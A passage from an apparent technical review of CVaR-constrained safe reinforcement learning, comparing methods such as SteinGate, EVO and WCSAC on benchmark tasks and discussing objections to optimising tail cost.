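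A later paper, *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026), measured EVO's over-budget episodes separately. It argues that estimating a tail during training is unreliable, and instead compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behaviour. The reference specifies how many episodes should have zero cost, how many may go over budget, and how the costs of the rest should be spread. If recent costs are close enough to the reference, the next update optimizes for reward. Otherwise, it optimizes only for lower cost.

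The next table gives the share of episodes within the budget of 25 during the last fifth of training, followed by the average return of those episodes. Simmer is a variant of Sauté RL that changes the budget gradually during training.

| Method | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | PointCircle1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8%, 19.2 | 25.7%, 22.9 | 77.5%, 47.2 |
| Sauté RL | 56.3%, 14.3 | 57.5%, 17.5 | 99.2%, 41.3 |
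| Simmer | 85.8%, 12.3 | 69.8%, 15.6 | 91.5%, 40.8 |
| EVO | 98.8%, 3.7 | 99.7%, 3.2 | 99.0%, 44.3 |
| SteinGate | 98.7%, 9.8 | 99.8%, 12.7 | 99.2%, 46.2 |

On the two Goal tasks, EVO and SteinGate both rarely exceed the budget, at about the same rate, but EVO's return is only a quarter to two-fifths of SteinGate's. On PointCircle1, staying within budget reduces either method's return only slightly.

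On PointGoal1, the budget-aware agent UCP-NR of Moghimi and Ávila Pires had a return of 23.3, compared with 9.8 for SteinGate, at a similar level of safety. UCP-NR stayed within the same budget in 99.1% of test episodes. The comparison is approximate because SteinGate's figures come from policies that were still training.

SteinGate replaces any cost above the budget with the budget itself before making its comparison, so it does not distinguish small overruns from large ones. The share of episodes within budget also does not measure how far the others exceed it. On PointGoal1, 1.3% of SteinGate's episodes went over budget. If each had a cost of 1,000, they would contribute 130 to CVaR_0.1.

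The papers therefore differ both in what they train for and in the evidence they give about the tail.

| Paper | What training limits | Evidence about the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Predicted CVaR | CVaR_0.9, CVaR_0.5 and CVaR_0.1 from 300 test episodes |
| McCarthy and colleagues | Predicted CVaR | CVaR_0.5 and CVaR_0.25 from 100 test episodes per run |
| *BCPPO* | Mean cost, with a penalty for disagreement between critics | Highest cost in 20 test episodes per run |
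| Gao and colleagues | Mean cost plus a margin | Mean cost and a combined score, both from training |
| Keswani and colleagues | Predicted CVaR | Mean cost in the main results |
| Chemingui and colleagues | Distance from a reference distribution | Share of late training episodes within budget |

### Objections to optimising CVaR

One objection is that these methods learn about cost from too few episodes. With α = 0.05, a method such as CPPO uses one in 20. Chemingui and colleagues add that the distribution shifts with every update, so a sample of bad episodes soon goes out of date. Gao and colleagues observe that extreme costs become rarer as the agent improves, which leaves less data when the estimate matters most.

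A distributional critic reduces this problem because it learns from every step of every episode. Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, propose another solution. They work with rewards, but the idea carries over to costs. For a fixed threshold η, the total cost of the tail episodes can be split into steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C\,\mathbf{1}\{C\ge\eta\}\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\,g_{t+1}\Big],$$

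where $g_{t+1}$ is the probability, given the situation after step t, that the episode's total cost will reach η. If a robot enters a hazard in an episode with a 60% chance of ending in the tail, the agent can count 0.6 of that violation immediately, without waiting for the episode to finish.

Kim and Min's proofs require totals that vary continuously, so they do not directly cover whole-number costs that are often zero. Their experiments used two small tasks with no cost constraint, in which the agent maximised its average reward over the worst tenth of episodes. In the first task, this average was 2.45 for their agent, 1.96 for an agent trained on the mean and 2.50 for the best possible policy. In the second, a grid with obstacles, the figures were −55.8, −58.4 and −53.3 respectively, so their method closed about half of the gap between the mean-trained agent and the best possible policy.

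The second objection, "blindness to success", is that an agent that maximises the CVaR of its reward learns from its failures and ignores its best episodes, so it may never discover how to do the task well. Constrained agents are less prone to this problem because CVaR applies only to their costs, and they still learn about reward from all episodes.

Kim and Min try to counter blindness to success by varying the threshold between episodes, which makes the agent act more boldly in some than in others. On the grid, agents that started from scratch still settled on poor behaviour. Only those that had first learned from an ordinary mean-trained policy found the safer route, and varying the threshold helped them find it faster and more consistently.

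Critics also say that training on CVaR makes agents too cautious. McCarthy and colleagues demonstrate this in a small maze with a budget of 5. A shortcut costs 2 if unguarded and 20 if guarded, while a longer route always costs 4. With a 10% chance of a guard, the shortcut's mean cost is 3.8, within budget, but its CVaR_0.05 is 20. An agent trained on CVaR_0.05 should therefore take the longer route.

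SAC-Lagrangian took the shortcut in every run. WCSAC learned the longer route in only three runs out of ten and could get stuck taking neither route, while ORAC learned the longer route in eight. When the chance of a guard was 15%, WCSAC learned the longer route in six runs and ORAC in ten. All the agents had help from a small bonus reward placed along that route. The longer route satisfied the CVaR limit throughout, so WCSAC's failures came from poor exploration rather than the limit.
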